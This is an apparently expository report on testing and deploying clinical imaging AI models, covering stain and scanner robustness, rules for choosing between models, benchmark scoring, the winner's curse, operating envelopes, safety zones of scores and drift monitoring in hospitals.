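ResNet50, an older network with no previous training on tissue images, lost far more accuracy than the six foundation models. Scanners from the same manufacturer produced both sets of images, so a change of manufacturer cannot explain the falls in accuracy. But the patients were different, and referrals from other hospitals may be harder cases. Accuracy across 14 diagnoses is also a different measure from AUC, so the results don't show that real stains do more damage than simulated ones.

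Adding 121 slides from the mixed collection to the training data significantly improved four of the seven models, including UNI-v2 and ResNet50. This suggests that unfamiliar slides caused at least some of their errors. Virchow, TITAN and PRISM did not improve significantly.

Studies that scan the same slides on several machines allow a closer comparison with the simulated ranges. *Generalisation of automatic tumour segmentation in histopathological whole-slide images* used Dice overlap to score a model that outlines tumours. *Robustness of Deep Learning Histogenomic Models*, an abstract from Tempus, a company that develops such models, tested predictions of microsatellite instability in prostate cancer. The endometrial cancer study also scanned its slides twice.

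| Study | Scanners | Score | Lowest | Highest | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endometrial cancer, UNI | 2 | AUC | 0.751 | 0.755 | 0.004 |
| Endometrial cancer, CTransPath | 2 | AUC | 0.748 | 0.756 | 0.008 |
| Tumour outlines | 5 | Dice overlap | 0.829 | 0.846 | 0.017 |
| Prostate cancer, Tempus | 2 | AUC | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.02 |

These gaps are similar in size to the smaller ranges in the simulation. That is roughly what we would expect from the reference library, since changing the scanner mainly affected stain strength, and changes in strength had little effect on a typical bowel cancer model. But three of the four rows compare only two scanners, and a range tends to grow with the number of conditions tested. Each row also describes one model or one group of similar models, while the largest simulated ranges came from the least steady of the 306 models. Real changes have produced larger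 gaps in older networks, such as the 0.081 that Miranda Ruiz and colleagues found across scanners and stains.

Individual patients' scores can change even when the AUC barely does. In the Tempus study, scores from the two scanners had a correlation of 0.89, so some patients moved up or down the ranking even though the AUC changed by only 0.02.

None of these studies checks the simulated stains directly. To do that, researchers would have to take a slide from one laboratory, simulate a second laboratory's stain on it, and compare the model's score on that image with its score on a slice of the same tumour stained by the second laboratory. They could do this for soft tissue tumours with the 14 tumours stained in 30 hospitals. PLISM's matching patches could show whether a simulated stain looks like the real one, but not whether it leads a model to the same diagnosis.

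## Choosing a model by score and range together

When a hospital compares models on both score and range, one model often has the higher score and another the smaller range, so the hospital needs a rule for choosing between them. People who agree on every figure can still choose different models because they use different rules.

### Five rules and three models

The invented Models A, B and C each have one AUC for the slides as collected and one for each of four simulated stains. The table shows the results of applying four rules to these models.

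| Rule | Model A | Model B | Model C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score as collected | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.80 | A |
| Smallest range | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0 | C |
| Highest worst-case score | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.80 | B |
| Smallest maximum regret | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.12 | A |

Regret is how far a model scores below the best available model in the same condition. With similar dyes, Model A scores 0.85 and Model B scores 0.87, so Model A's regret is 0.02. Model A is the best of the three models in every other condition, so its maximum regret is 0.02. Model B's regret is 0.03 in three conditions.

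Under a fifth rule, the hospital sets a minimum score and buys the model with the smallest range among those that reach it. The choice depends on the minimum. If the hospital requires 0.90 on the slides as collected, only Model A qualifies. At 0.85, Models A and B qualify, and the hospital would buy B because its range is smaller. At 0.80, all three qualify, and the hospital would buy Model C, which has the smallest range.

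A laboratory with one scanner and a closely controlled staining method can reasonably choose the model with the highest score on the test slides as collected, provided its own slides look like them. It gains little from a model that stays stable under stains the laboratory never produces. A referral centre that reads slides from dozens of laboratories lacks this control over staining and scanning. The worst-case score matters more there if a wrong answer could deprive a patient of an effective treatment and no later test would catch the mistake.

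Comparing models by maximum regret suits a hospital that will buy one of them in any case and doesn't know which conditions it will meet. Setting a minimum score and then choosing the model with the smallest range among those that reach it suits a trial or screening programme that runs at many sites, where results have to be good enough for the clinical purpose and comparable between sites. The hospital should base the minimum on the clinical purpose and set it before anyone sees the scores.

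Range alone is not a good reason to choose a model in any clinical situation. Model C has a range of zero because it performs equally poorly in all five conditions, and it performs worse than both other models in each of them.

*Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) compares rules of this kind for water supply and flood protection, where planners must also choose without knowing future conditions. It breaks each rule into three decisions: what to measure (the score itself, the shortfall from the best option, or whether the score meets a pass mark), which conditions to count, and how to combine the results. Worst-case score and maximum regret both depend on a single condition for each model. They favour different models here only because the first uses the score and the second uses the shortfall.

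Some of these differences are also too small to be a reliable basis for choosing a model. If each AUC has a standard error of 0.018, and the errors of two models tested on the same patients have a correlation of 0.8, the difference between their AUCs has a standard error of about 0.011. Model B's advantage of 0.02 in the worst case is less than two standard errors, and the gap of 0.01 between the two maximum regrets could easily be due to chance.

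### Regret, and what it is measured in

A worst-case rule can give too much weight to a condition that is hard for every model. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) shows this by testing two ways of estimating an average on a noiseless data source and a very noisy one. The figures are errors, so lower is better.

| | Error without noise | Error with noise | Worst error | Maximum regret |
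|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate 1 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Estimate 2 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Estimate 2 has the lower worst-case error, but only by 0.03, and it is far less accurate on the clean data. Noise alone accounts for 0.25 of the error on the noisy data. No estimate could avoid this part, so regret subtracts it. Similarly, some scans are so poor that no model can read them well, and they shouldn't determine which model is chosen for all the others.

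But regret also has a weakness, because it depends on which models are compared. For example, a Model E might score 0.90 with similar dyes and 0.75 in every other condition. No hospital would buy it, but including it raises the best score for similar dyes from 0.87 to 0.90. Model A's maximum regret then rises to 0.05 while Model B's stays at 0.03, so the choice switches from A to B although neither model has changed. Agarwal and Zhang give an example where the worst-case rule leads to what they consider the better choice. There too, regret is measured against a candidate that is excellent in one condition and terrible in the other, and the two rules agree once that candidate is removed.

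A shortfall in AUC is also only a rough guide to harm to patients. Manski (2021), in *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice*, considers accuracy in test samples an unsatisfactory basis for clinical decisions and judges rules for choosing a treatment by their maximum regret. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) similarly objects that error rates do not reflect how much is lost with each error.

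Suppose a missed case does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, as in the ovarian tumour example. The next table gives invented results at a fixed threshold for 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease.

| | Missed cases | False alarms | Harm (9 × missed + false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, as collected | 17 | 155 | 308 |
| Model B, as collected | 20 | 183 | 363 |
| Model A, similar dyes | 41 | 95 | 464 |
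| Model B, similar dyes | 22 | 183 | 381 |

These counts are consistent with the two models' AUCs. Similar dyes lower Model A's scores as well as its AUC, so more patients with the disease fall below the threshold. Measured in harm, Model A's maximum regret across these two conditions is 83 and Model B's is 55, so a hospital that wanted to minimize its maximum regret would buy Model B. It would buy Model A if it measured regret in AUC instead.

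### Weighting conditions by how likely they are

None of the five rules takes account of how often a condition occurs. A hospital that knows this can calculate a weighted average instead. If a share q of its working days produce slides with similar dyes and the rest produce slides like those in the test set, the averages are

Model A: 0.91 − 0.06q

Model B: 0.88 − 0.01q

The two averages are equal when q is 0.6. Model A therefore has the higher average unless similar dyes occur on more than 60% of days, even though its worst-case score is lower.

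This average is appropriate only if the hospital compares patients with others whose slides have the same stain. If pale and dark slides arrive together, the differences in stain can put patients in the wrong order, and an average of separate AUCs doesn't count those errors. Testers can include them by giving each test slide a random stain, in the proportions the hospital expects, and calculating one AUC for the mixture.

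Schoenpflug and colleagues advise laboratories to measure the dye strength and colour of their routine slides over time. A laboratory could base the weights on these records, which would show how often each condition arises. The records would give little information about a scanner the laboratory has not yet bought.

A hospital without such records might weight all conditions equally. In the example, this gives Model A an average of 0.898 and Model B 0.880. Equal weighting is not fully neutral, because the averages depend on how testers divide up the conditions. If the testers had simulated similar dyes on three scanners and got the same scores each time, that condition would count three times, and Model A's lead would shrink from 0.018 to 0.007. The worst-case score and maximum regret would not change.

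Rare failures also barely affect a weighted average. A condition that occurs on 1% of days can lower the average AUC by at most 0.01, even if the model ranks every patient wrongly on those days. For a serious disease, it is safer to first exclude models that fall below a minimum AUC in any plausible condition, then compare the rest by weighted average.

### Discarding models that are worse on every measure

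A hospital can sometimes shorten its list of models without weighting the measures. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The hospital loses nothing by discarding a dominated model, as long as the measures cover everything it cares about.

Whether the hospital can rule out Model C depends on which measures it uses. If it uses only the score as collected and the range, none of the three models dominates another, and Model C remains an option because its range is zero. If it uses the scores in all five conditions, Models A and B both dominate Model C. Neither A nor B dominates the other, since Model A is better in four conditions and Model B in one.

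Using the range as a measure can also rule out a useful model. Among the ten selected pathology models, the best one built on UNI2-h has a higher AUC on the data as collected and a smaller range than either model built on H-Optimus-1. Choosing on these two measures would therefore rule out both H-Optimus-1 models, but one of them reached an AUC of 0.920 with strong stain, tied for the highest in the study. A laboratory that stains strongly would want to keep that model on its list.

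Dominance becomes less useful as the number of measures grows. Suppose two models are equally good and differ only by chance, independently on each measure. The probability that one appears to dominate the other is 50% with two measures but only about 6% with five. With many measures, most candidates therefore remain, and some of the others are eliminated by chance. Discarding a model is reasonable only when at least one of the differences is larger than chance would explain.

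### CRS-Bench and the problem with a combined score

Some researchers combine several measures into one number. Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *CRS-Bench*, do this for 15 encoders, pretrained networks that turn a medical image into a list of numbers for a simpler classifier. They tested the encoders on skin photographs, photographs of the retina and chest X-rays, and measured four things:

- discrimination, meaning AUC;
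- calibration;
- label efficiency, the share of its AUC that an encoder keeps when the classifier learns from only 1% to 25% of the labelled images;
- robustness.

For robustness, they altered the images with blur, JPEG compression, lower contrast, noise and cropping, each at three strengths. They also took classifiers trained on chest X-rays from one collection, CheXpert, and tested them on another, MIMIC-CXR, which comes from a different institution. The formula is

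robustness = 1 − average of (mean drop, largest drop, drop at the other institution)

Each drop is a fraction of the AUC on unaltered images. The last term applies only to chest X-rays. Unlike the robustness range, this measure treats an improvement as a drop of zero.

The combined score is

score = 0.60 × D + 0.25 × S + 0.15 × W

D is the share of the other encoders that this one dominates on the four measures. For S and W, the researchers rescale every measure from 0 to 1. S is one minus the average squared distance from a perfect 1, and W is the encoder's lowest rescaled value. For example, an encoder with rescaled values of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 that dominates six of the 14 others has a D of 0.43, an S of 0.87 and a W of 0.5, which give a combined score of 0.55.

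Ranking by this score instead of AUC reversed the order of 21 of the 105 pairs of encoders. MedGemma had the highest AUC, at 0.909, but PanDerm rose from fourth on AUC to first on the combined score, with 0.703 to MedSigLIP's 0.701. When the researchers resampled their results, PanDerm came first 66% of the time and MedSigLIP 34%, and these two and MedGemma were always the top three. The researchers resampled five random seeds but not the patients, so the resampling probably understates the uncertainty.

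Some of the reversals have a simpler cause, which is a missing result. CheXzero, an encoder for chest X-rays, ranks 11th on AUC but fifth on the combined score. Its average AUC looks low because it has no result for the retinal photographs, on which the other encoders usually scored much higher than on chest X-rays. On the two collections that all 15 encoders share, its AUC ranks sixth. Using only those two collections for the AUC ranking, and leaving the combined ranking unchanged, removes five of the six reversals that involve CheXzero. But other pairs also change, and the total stays at 21.

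The combined score also depends on which other encoders are in the comparison. If six weak encoders were added and the encoder in the example dominated them all, it would dominate 12 of 20 instead of six of 14, and its score would rise from 0.55 to 0.65 with no change in its performance. In 30 trials, Lin and colleagues added three encoders to a group of 12 and recalculated everything. The existing scores moved by 0.053 on average and by as much as 0.167, far more than the 0.002 gap between first and second place.

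Their solution is to keep the 15 encoders as a permanent reference group. Each new encoder is compared with that group, so published scores do not change. The scores still only describe how an encoder compares with those 15, so a hospital cannot tell from a score of 0.70 whether the encoder is good enough for its patients. Future encoders that beat the whole group on a measure will all get the maximum of 1 for it, until someone chooses a new group.

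The combined score did poorly at predicting results on other data. Lin and colleagues left out one collection at a time and ranked the encoders on the rest, and the top encoder was never the best on the omitted collection. The combined score had a rank correlation of 0.529 with AUC at the other institution, compared with 0.864 for plain AUC on CheXpert. This comparison favours plain AUC because the result being predicted is also an AUC on similar images, but hospitals often want to predict that result.

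The top three models stayed the same through 1,000 random changes to the weights in the formula. The type of image mattered more than the weights. PanDerm came first overall, but its AUC on chest X-rays was 0.733, against MedSigLIP's 0.816. A radiology department should use the four measures for chest X-rays instead of the overall ranking.

### Why the best of many models looks better than it is

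Every rule so far uses the measured scores as if they were the true ones. But the model with the highest measured score is likely to have been lucky in the test, so its score tends to be too high. Zrnic and Fithian (2024) describe this problem, which arises when people pick the best of several candidates, in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*.

Suppose 300 models all have a true AUC of 0.88. As before, each measured AUC has a standard error of 0.018, and the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.8 because the models are tested on the same patients. The part of the error that differs between models then has a standard deviation of 0.018 × √0.2, or about 0.008. On average, the winner's score is too high by this standard deviation times the expected maximum of 300 independent standard normal values.

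| Models compared | Expected maximum | Excess in the winner's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.012 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.020 |
| 300 | 2.88 | 0.023 |

The best of the 300 models would have a measured AUC of about 0.903. If a hospital required 0.90, about two models would pass by chance, although none would have a true AUC that high. The smallest measured range is likely to be too small for the same reason.

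Real models differ in quality, which reduces the problem. In the simulations in *Valuing Winners*, the bias was largest when samples were small and candidates nearly tied, and very small when one candidate was clearly ahead. Developers of medical imaging models often have small samples and near ties. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined 347 papers from a leading 2023 conference, most of which claimed to outperform earlier methods. In the papers on classification, the median lead over the next best method was 0.01 in accuracy, and the median test set had 500 images. The researchers estimated that the claim had more than a 5% chance of being false in 86% of these papers, and more than a 30% chance in 58%. They had to use other datasets to estimate how often competing models agree, but the result held when they varied that estimate. Confirming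 a lead of 0.01 would take at least eight times as many images.

The simplest remedy, as with the ten pathology models, is to choose the model using one group of patients and report its score and range from another. In the example, the winner's AUC in the second group would average 0.88, its true value, because its luck in the first group doesn't carry over. The hospital can use the second group only once, because if it dislikes the result and tries the runner-up on the same patients, those patients become part of the selection.

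Splitting the patients makes the estimates less precise. Rink and Brannath (2022), in *Post-Selection Confidence Bounds for Prediction Performance*, propose evaluating several promising models in the second group and correcting for the choice among them. They resample the patients many times, record the largest amount by which any model exceeds its expected score in each resample, and use these amounts to lower the selected model's confidence bound. In their simulations the corrected bounds were reliable, and with small samples the method found better models than the usual practice of evaluating only one.

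The correction requires the predictions of every model in the final comparison, so a hospital that sees only the supplier's chosen product can't apply it. The hospital can still ask how many versions the supplier tried and whether the published score comes from patients whose data weren't used to choose the product.

### When no model is good enough

A hospital may find that no candidate meets its requirements. For example, the limits in the pathology study are an AUC above 0.90 and a range below 0.03. Model A fails on range, and Models B and C fail on score. Relaxing the limits after seeing the results would defeat the purpose of setting them in advance. The hospital can keep its existing test, look for other models, or ask a supplier to retrain one.

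In *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI models*, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) present ModelAuditor, a tool for finding out what to retrain. A large language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the study, questions the user about the task and where the clinical model will run. Two copies of the language model then debate which measures to use and which of 22 simulated image changes to apply. The software runs the tests, by default on a tenth of the data, and the language model writes a report that recommends random image changes for retraining. An audit takes five to ten minutes on a laptop and costs less than half a dollar.

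In one trial, researchers described a plan to use a melanoma model on smartphone pictures from rural clinics. The audit found that modest changes in brightness lowered the model's sensitivity from 0.59 to 0.47. The model also did worse on a separate set of photographs with uneven lighting and off-centre lesions, where its AUC was more than 15% lower. According to the written report, the model would miss one in three melanomas under typical clinic lighting, but at a sensitivity of 0.47 it would miss more than half. Users should check the report against the figures.

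Kuhn and Buettner also retrained four network designs with the recommended changes and tested them on real data from other sources. They claim this recovered 15–25% of the lost performance, but don't make clear what the percentage refers to. Their detailed results are enough to calculate the recovery in balanced accuracy for one task, detecting cancer in lymph node tissue from a hospital not included in the training data.

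| Network | Familiar hospitals | New hospital | Loss recovered with AutoAugment | Loss recovered with ModelAuditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 98.9% | 87.1% | 40% | 70% |
| ResNet-152 | 99.0% | 88.5% | 47% | 61% |
| VGG-19 | 98.9% | 95.2% | 28% | 29% |
| Vision Transformer | 98.3% | 73.8% | 52% | 60% |

By this calculation, the recovery is larger than claimed. However, the original networks were trained without random image changes, so they were easy to improve. AutoAugment, a standard set of changes designed for everyday photographs, achieved much of the same gain without an audit. On chest X-rays from another institution, ModelAuditor's advantage over AutoAugment was 0.001 to 0.007 in AUC, which is within the variation between training runs. ModelAuditor did better on skin images from an Australian clinic, where it raised the AUC of all four networks, though one by only 0.002,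 while AutoAugment lowered the AUC of three.

The tool works only for models that read images, and a weaker language model might choose worse tests. Its 22 simulated changes are generic, such as blur, rotation and brightness, and their settings aren't taken from real stains or scanners. Kuhn and Buettner accept that no catalogue of simulated changes can be complete and recommend monitoring the model in use. A hospital usually can't retrain a product it has bought, so it would have to pass the findings to the supplier.

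A retrained model needs a new test, because retraining may have changed its range and its scores in every condition. The hospital should test it on patients who were not in the first comparison, and include at least one condition that the supplier did not use in training.

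## Finding and enforcing the conditions in which a model is safe to use

Once a hospital has chosen a model, it has to decide which scans, slides or records the model may read. The operating envelope is the set of conditions in which tests have shown that the model meets a requirement fixed in advance. A condition belongs to the envelope if

lower confidence bound of the chosen measure ≥ required value

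The measure could be sensitivity, specificity or AUC. The rule uses the lower end of the confidence interval because the measured score may be high by chance. A model still makes mistakes inside its envelope, but probably no more often than the hospital agreed to accept.

### An envelope for CT dose

Suppose a hospital wants to lower the radiation dose of its chest CT scans and keep using a model that detects a lung disease. It requires a lower bound of 0.85 for sensitivity. Testers take normal-dose scans from 200 patients with the disease, simulate four lower doses and run the model on every version at the same threshold. For a sensitivity p measured on n patients, the usual approximate 95% interval has a lower bound of

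p − 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

At half the dose, the model finds 182 of the 200 patients. The sensitivity is 0.91, and the bound is 0.91 − 1.96 × 0.020, or about 0.87.

| Dose | Patients found | Sensitivity | 95% interval | Lower bound at least 0.85? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 188 | 0.94 | 0.91–0.97 | yes |
| 75% | 186 | 0.93 | 0.89–0.97 | yes |
| 50% | 182 | 0.91 | 0.87–0.95 | yes |
| 35% | 174 | 0.87 | 0.82–0.92 | no |
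| 25% | 156 | 0.78 | 0.72–0.84 | no |

The envelope therefore ends at 50% of the normal dose. At 25%, the whole interval lies below 0.85, so the model is almost certainly not good enough. At 35%, the measured sensitivity is above 0.85 but the interval extends below it, so the result is inconclusive. If the true sensitivity there is 0.87, confirming that it meets the requirement would take about 1,100 patients with the disease.

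The size of the envelope thus depends on the number of patients in the test. With 50 patients and the same sensitivities, the bound at half the dose would be 0.83, and the envelope would end at 75%.

A hospital will usually set a requirement for specificity too, and may use the model only where it meets both requirements. If noisy images made the model flag more healthy patients, specificity could be too low at 75% of the dose even though sensitivity is still high enough at 50%.

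Each extra condition also gives testers another chance to admit, by luck, one in which the model falls short. With doses, they can keep the overall risk of this at about 2.5%, however many they try, by starting at 100%, working downwards and stopping at the first failure. Stains have no natural order, but testers who try four can get the same protection from stricter bounds, such as the lower ends of 98.75% intervals.

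The confidence bound accounts for chance in which patients were sampled, but not for errors in the simulation. Simulations predict the size of a drop in performance less reliably than its direction, and an envelope depends on the size. The hospital should therefore treat the 50% limit as provisional until it has tested the model on real scans taken at about that dose.

The required value should depend on the clinical task. In its draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, lists three considerations for this choice: how serious the disease is, whether another step in care would catch an error, and whether anyone acts on the output without a clinician checking it. A bound of 0.85 might be enough for a model that gives a radiologist a second opinion but far too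 low for one that sends patients home.

### Range, intended use and design domain

The robustness range is one number for a fixed set of conditions. In the dose example, the range of sensitivity is 0.94 − 0.78 = 0.16, but a hospital can't tell from this number whether it may scan at half the dose. A model with a small range may still have no safe operating envelope, since it can do equally badly at every dose.

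A device's intended use is the manufacturer's statement of what it is for and which patients it covers. A label might cover chest CT in adults without mentioning dose, so an envelope that limits dose would be narrower than the label. A hospital that uses an adult tool on teenagers is outside the intended use even if its own tests find the tool accurate for them. Labels can also be unclear. The Royal College of Radiologists (2026), in *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*, cites a finding that suitability for children is unclear for 41% of devices, and advises hospitals to get written confirmation from the supplier.

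Engineers of self-driving cars use a similar idea, the operational design domain. This is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other circumstances for which they designed the driving system. They can specify it before any test, whereas an operating envelope comes from test results. A developer of a clinical model could write a design domain first, test the model under those conditions, and publish the part of the domain where it passed as the operating envelope.

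### Safe zones of model scores

An operating envelope sorts images and records by how hospitals produced them, but another approach sorts patients by the score the model gives them. *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of this approach called Safety-Aware Receiver Operating Characteristic (SA-ROC).

The hospital chooses two targets. One is the lowest acceptable positive predictive value, the share of patients with high scores who have the disease. The other is the lowest acceptable negative predictive value, the share of patients with low scores who don't. Software then searches the hospital's past cases for two cutoffs:

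- the lowest score at which the patients at or above it meet the positive target;
- the highest score at which the patients below it meet the negative target.

The model may act alone on patients beyond either cutoff, and a clinician must review everyone in the "gray zone" between them.

Kim and colleagues applied this to two FDA-cleared mammography models and 1,000 past cases. One model had an AUC of 0.928 and the other 0.882. When the researchers allowed no missed cancers, the model with the lower AUC ruled out cancer in 290 women and the other in only 167, a difference of 123 (interval 87 to 150). A single cancer with a very low score can stop a model from ruling out cancer in anyone with a higher score, even if the model ranks nearly all the other patients well.

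This also makes the result less reliable. Even with a cutoff fixed beforehand, finding no cancer among 290 women would be compatible with a true rate of about 1%. The researchers chose the cutoff to produce no errors on these same cases, so the true rate could be higher. Kim and colleagues warn that cutoffs at such strict targets depend on very few cases and may be unstable. The operating envelope's rule partly addresses this problem by comparing the target with a confidence bound.

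A zone can also meet its overall target even if the model performs poorly in part of it. Suppose the 900 patients with the lowest scores include no one with cancer, and the next 100 include ten. The negative predictive value for all 1,000 is 99%, so a hospital with that target could let the model clear them all, even though one in ten of the patients nearest the cutoff has cancer.

Predictive values depend on how common the disease is, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. A target of 99% for negative predictive value is hard to meet in a clinic where a third of patients have cancer, but in a screening programme where 0.8% do, a model that cleared everyone would reach 99.2%.

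A hospital can use both methods if it applies the envelope first. It would check that a scan resembles those on which the model passed its tests, and only then use the score to decide who reviews it. A new scanner that lowers every score by a few points would move some patients with cancer into the rule-out zone, even though the cutoffs had not changed.

### Gaps between tested conditions

Testers can try only some of the conditions a hospital might meet, so they need a reason to assume how a model will perform in the rest. They have a good reason for dose, because a lower dose means more noise, and more noise usually makes detection harder. A model that passes at 100%, 75% and 50% dose will therefore probably pass at 60%.

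That reasoning doesn't show exactly where the envelope ends. With 200 patients, the model has to find at least 179 to meet the requirement. A straight line between the results at 50% and 35% of the dose would reach that level at about 44%. But sensitivity could stay level down to 40% of the dose and then fall, or it could drop at a dose just below 50%. The hospital should keep the limit at 50% or test more doses between 35% and 50%.

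For other changes, performance may not rise or fall steadily. The stroke model tested under simulated noise, for example, did best at an intermediate setting. Testers who tried only the two extremes would have missed that peak, and they could miss a dip in the same way. So tests on only the weakest and strongest stains can't establish that the model is safe to use on every stain between them.

Changes that are acceptable separately can also be unacceptable together. Halving the dose multiplies the noise in a CT image by about 1.41. Suppose the hospital also switches to a sharper reconstruction filter, which multiplies the noise by 1.41 again. If sensitivity depends only on the amount of noise, it is 0.91 after either change alone, and the model passes. Both changes together double the noise, as cutting the dose to a quarter would, and the model fails because sensitivity falls to 0.78.

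Testing every combination is soon impractical. Five kinds of change with four settings each have 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Testing the changes only two at a time reduces this to 160. Testers can reduce the number further by starting with changes that tend to occur together in practice, such as a strong stain and similar dye colours. The envelope should allow only one change at a time, except for combinations they have tested.

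### Tempus's limits for tissue slides

Tempus has published limits of this kind for its own model that predicts microsatellite instability in prostate cancer. The company's researchers, Hu, Nagpal and colleagues, reported them in a 2024 conference abstract, *Robustness of Deep Learning Histogenomic Models to Tissue Area, Tumor Purity*. They trained the model on 4,015 slides and validated it on another 1,523, of which 4.3%, or about 65, came from unstable tumours.

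To imitate a small sample, they gave the model only a random selection of the square tiles from each slide. The AUC stayed stable down to 50 tiles, or 0.6 mm² of tissue. A needle biopsy provides much more than that, so requiring at least 50 tiles would exclude hardly any patients.

The other limit was on tumour purity, the proportion of tumour in the tissue. Pathologists marked the tumour on 60 slides, half of them from unstable tumours. The researchers then built sets of 200 tiles with different proportions of tumour and surrounding tissue, and repeated this ten times with new random tiles. The AUC began to fall once fewer than half the tiles showed tumour. About a quarter of the slides in the company's data were below that level, so enforcing the limit would affect many patients.

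These limits are useful because a laboratory can measure both before it runs the model. The abstract describes only where performance began to change and gives no required AUC, so the limits are not yet an operating envelope. The purity result is also based on few slides. An AUC of 0.84 measured on 30 slides of each kind would have a 95% interval about 0.2 wide. Repeating the test with other tiles from the same slides doesn't add patients.

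The simulated small samples may also have been too easy. Random tiles come from all over a large slide, while a real small biopsy comes from one spot and may miss variation in the tumour. Hu and colleagues also describe testing the two limits separately. At 50% purity, their sets still contained 100 tumour tiles, but a sample at both limits would contain only 25.

### Checking each scan or slide

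An envelope protects patients only if someone compares their data with it. In the dose example, measuring the noise in each scan is safer than relying on the recorded dose setting, which can miss differences that affect the image. A large patient's scan is noisier than a small patient's at the same setting. If normal scans have noise of 10 Hounsfield units, the limit of half the normal dose corresponds to noise of about 14. Because the measurement has some error, the hospital might set its cutoff at 13.

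Software can then accept the scan, reject it, or show the result with a warning. A warning keeps more information available, but clinicians who see many warnings may stop reading them, a risk IMDRF lists as alert fatigue. Rejection is clearer, as long as staff know that it happened and why. The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* encourages manufacturers to show whether the model processed or rejected an image and to give the reason, such as poor quality or an unsupported format.

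Staff can sometimes repair rejected data. The College recommends training radiology technologists to judge and correct the quality of images that go to a model. A laboratory can rescan a blurred slide, or cut and stain another slice of the same tissue. Repeating a CT scan would expose the patient to more radiation, but if the hospital has kept the raw measurements, it can use them to reconstruct the image with a softer filter. Software that corrects the stain or noise needs its own test, because stain normalisation lowered the AUC in the endometrial cancer study.

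Limits on safe use apply only to the version of the model that was tested. The Royal College of Radiologists describes a hospital that ran the old and new versions of a lung nodule tool on the same CT scans after an update. The versions disagreed about the number of nodules in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the difference in measured size was large enough to change the follow-up.

### Monitoring the mix of patients

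Checks on single images can miss a change in the patient mix. If a clinic starts to receive mostly older patients, each scan may still look familiar even though the model's average performance has changed. Detecting the change in patients requires comparing groups of images.

Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, tested ways to detect changes in a model's input data, using 130,486 photographs of the retina. They first trained a model to find diabetic eye disease. Its sensitivity for disease that needs referral ranged from 0.50 to 0.79 between ethnic groups, so a change in the patient mix could considerably change the share of these cases it misses.

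Their best detector was a second network, trained to tell earlier images from new ones. The network can do no better than chance if the two sets come from the same kind of patients and cameras, so if it beats chance on images it wasn't trained on, the sets differ. The method needs no diagnoses for the new patients. The table shows how many images it needed from each set.

| Simulated change | Images for training | Images for testing | Changes detected |
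|---|---|---|---|
| Images too poor to use | 100 | about 50 | 100% |
| Image quality, within the usual range | 500 | 500 | 100% |
| Other eye diseases present | 500 | 500 | 100% |
| Patient's sex | 30,000 | 500 | 79% |

The most obvious change took 150 images to detect, and the subtlest took more than 30,000. A small clinic might need years to collect that many. Koch and colleagues also found that weaker changes were harder to detect, so a gradual change in a hospital's patients could go unnoticed for longer than these figures suggest.

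That study simulated its changes within one dataset. More recently, Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, ran a test on two real hospitals, using records from patients monitored for sepsis. For each of 34 recorded features, they compared the distribution in a new batch of patients with the distribution in earlier patients from Hospital A. Their drift score appears to be the share of features whose distributions differ by more than chance would explain. A published score of 0.412, for example, is 14 out of 34.

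They calculated this score for batches of patients from Hospital A and Hospital B. The score separated the two hospitals with an AUC of 0.82 when batches had 25 patients, and 1.00 when they had 100 or more. At the minor-drift threshold of 0.30, the detector raised no false alarms, but it caught every batch from Hospital B only when batches had at least 500 patients. In smaller batches, too few features differed clearly enough to reach the threshold. A unit that admits 20 patients a day would need 25 days to collect 500.

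A high drift score shows that the inputs have changed, but the model may be as accurate as before. It is more dangerous if the model becomes less accurate while the score stays low. Afdideh and colleagues note that their score can't detect a change in the link between the inputs and the disease, as when a new virus makes fever a poorer sign of bacterial sepsis. Detecting such a change requires comparing the model's predictions with confirmed diagnoses.

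The Royal College of Radiologists recommends regular audits against pathology results or patient outcomes where possible. Between full audits, a department can track how often the model and radiologists disagree. In the College's example, disagreement about collapsed lungs rises from 3% to 8% over two audits. The department reviews those cases and monitors the model more closely until it finds the cause.

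### Patients whose data the model refuses

Refusing a scan prevents one kind of error but can cause another if nobody takes over. The Royal College of Radiologists gives a hypothetical example. A hospital uses an AI tool to move abnormal CT head scans to the top of the radiologist's list. A child arrives with bleeding in the brain, but the tool isn't approved for children and doesn't prioritise the scan. The radiographer notices the abnormality but says nothing, assuming the tool will flag it, and the report comes several hours late.

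The tool stayed within its intended use, but the child was still put at risk because staff didn't know about the limit. In the College's example, the department keeps using the tool for adults and sends every child's head scan to the top of the list. Any hospital that enforces an envelope needs a similar plan, with a named person who has enough time to read the rejected scans. If the model rejects 10% of 200 scans a day, someone has to read 20 without it.

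Performance figures should also account for patients whose scans the model refuses. Suppose a model refuses the scans of 10% of patients with the disease and finds the disease in 94% of the rest. It then finds 0.90 × 0.94, or about 85%, of all patients with the disease. Whether the service finds the disease in patients whose scans were refused depends on the people who read those scans. If the refusal rate isn't reported, a developer could raise a model's published sensitivity by having it refuse more of the difficult cases.

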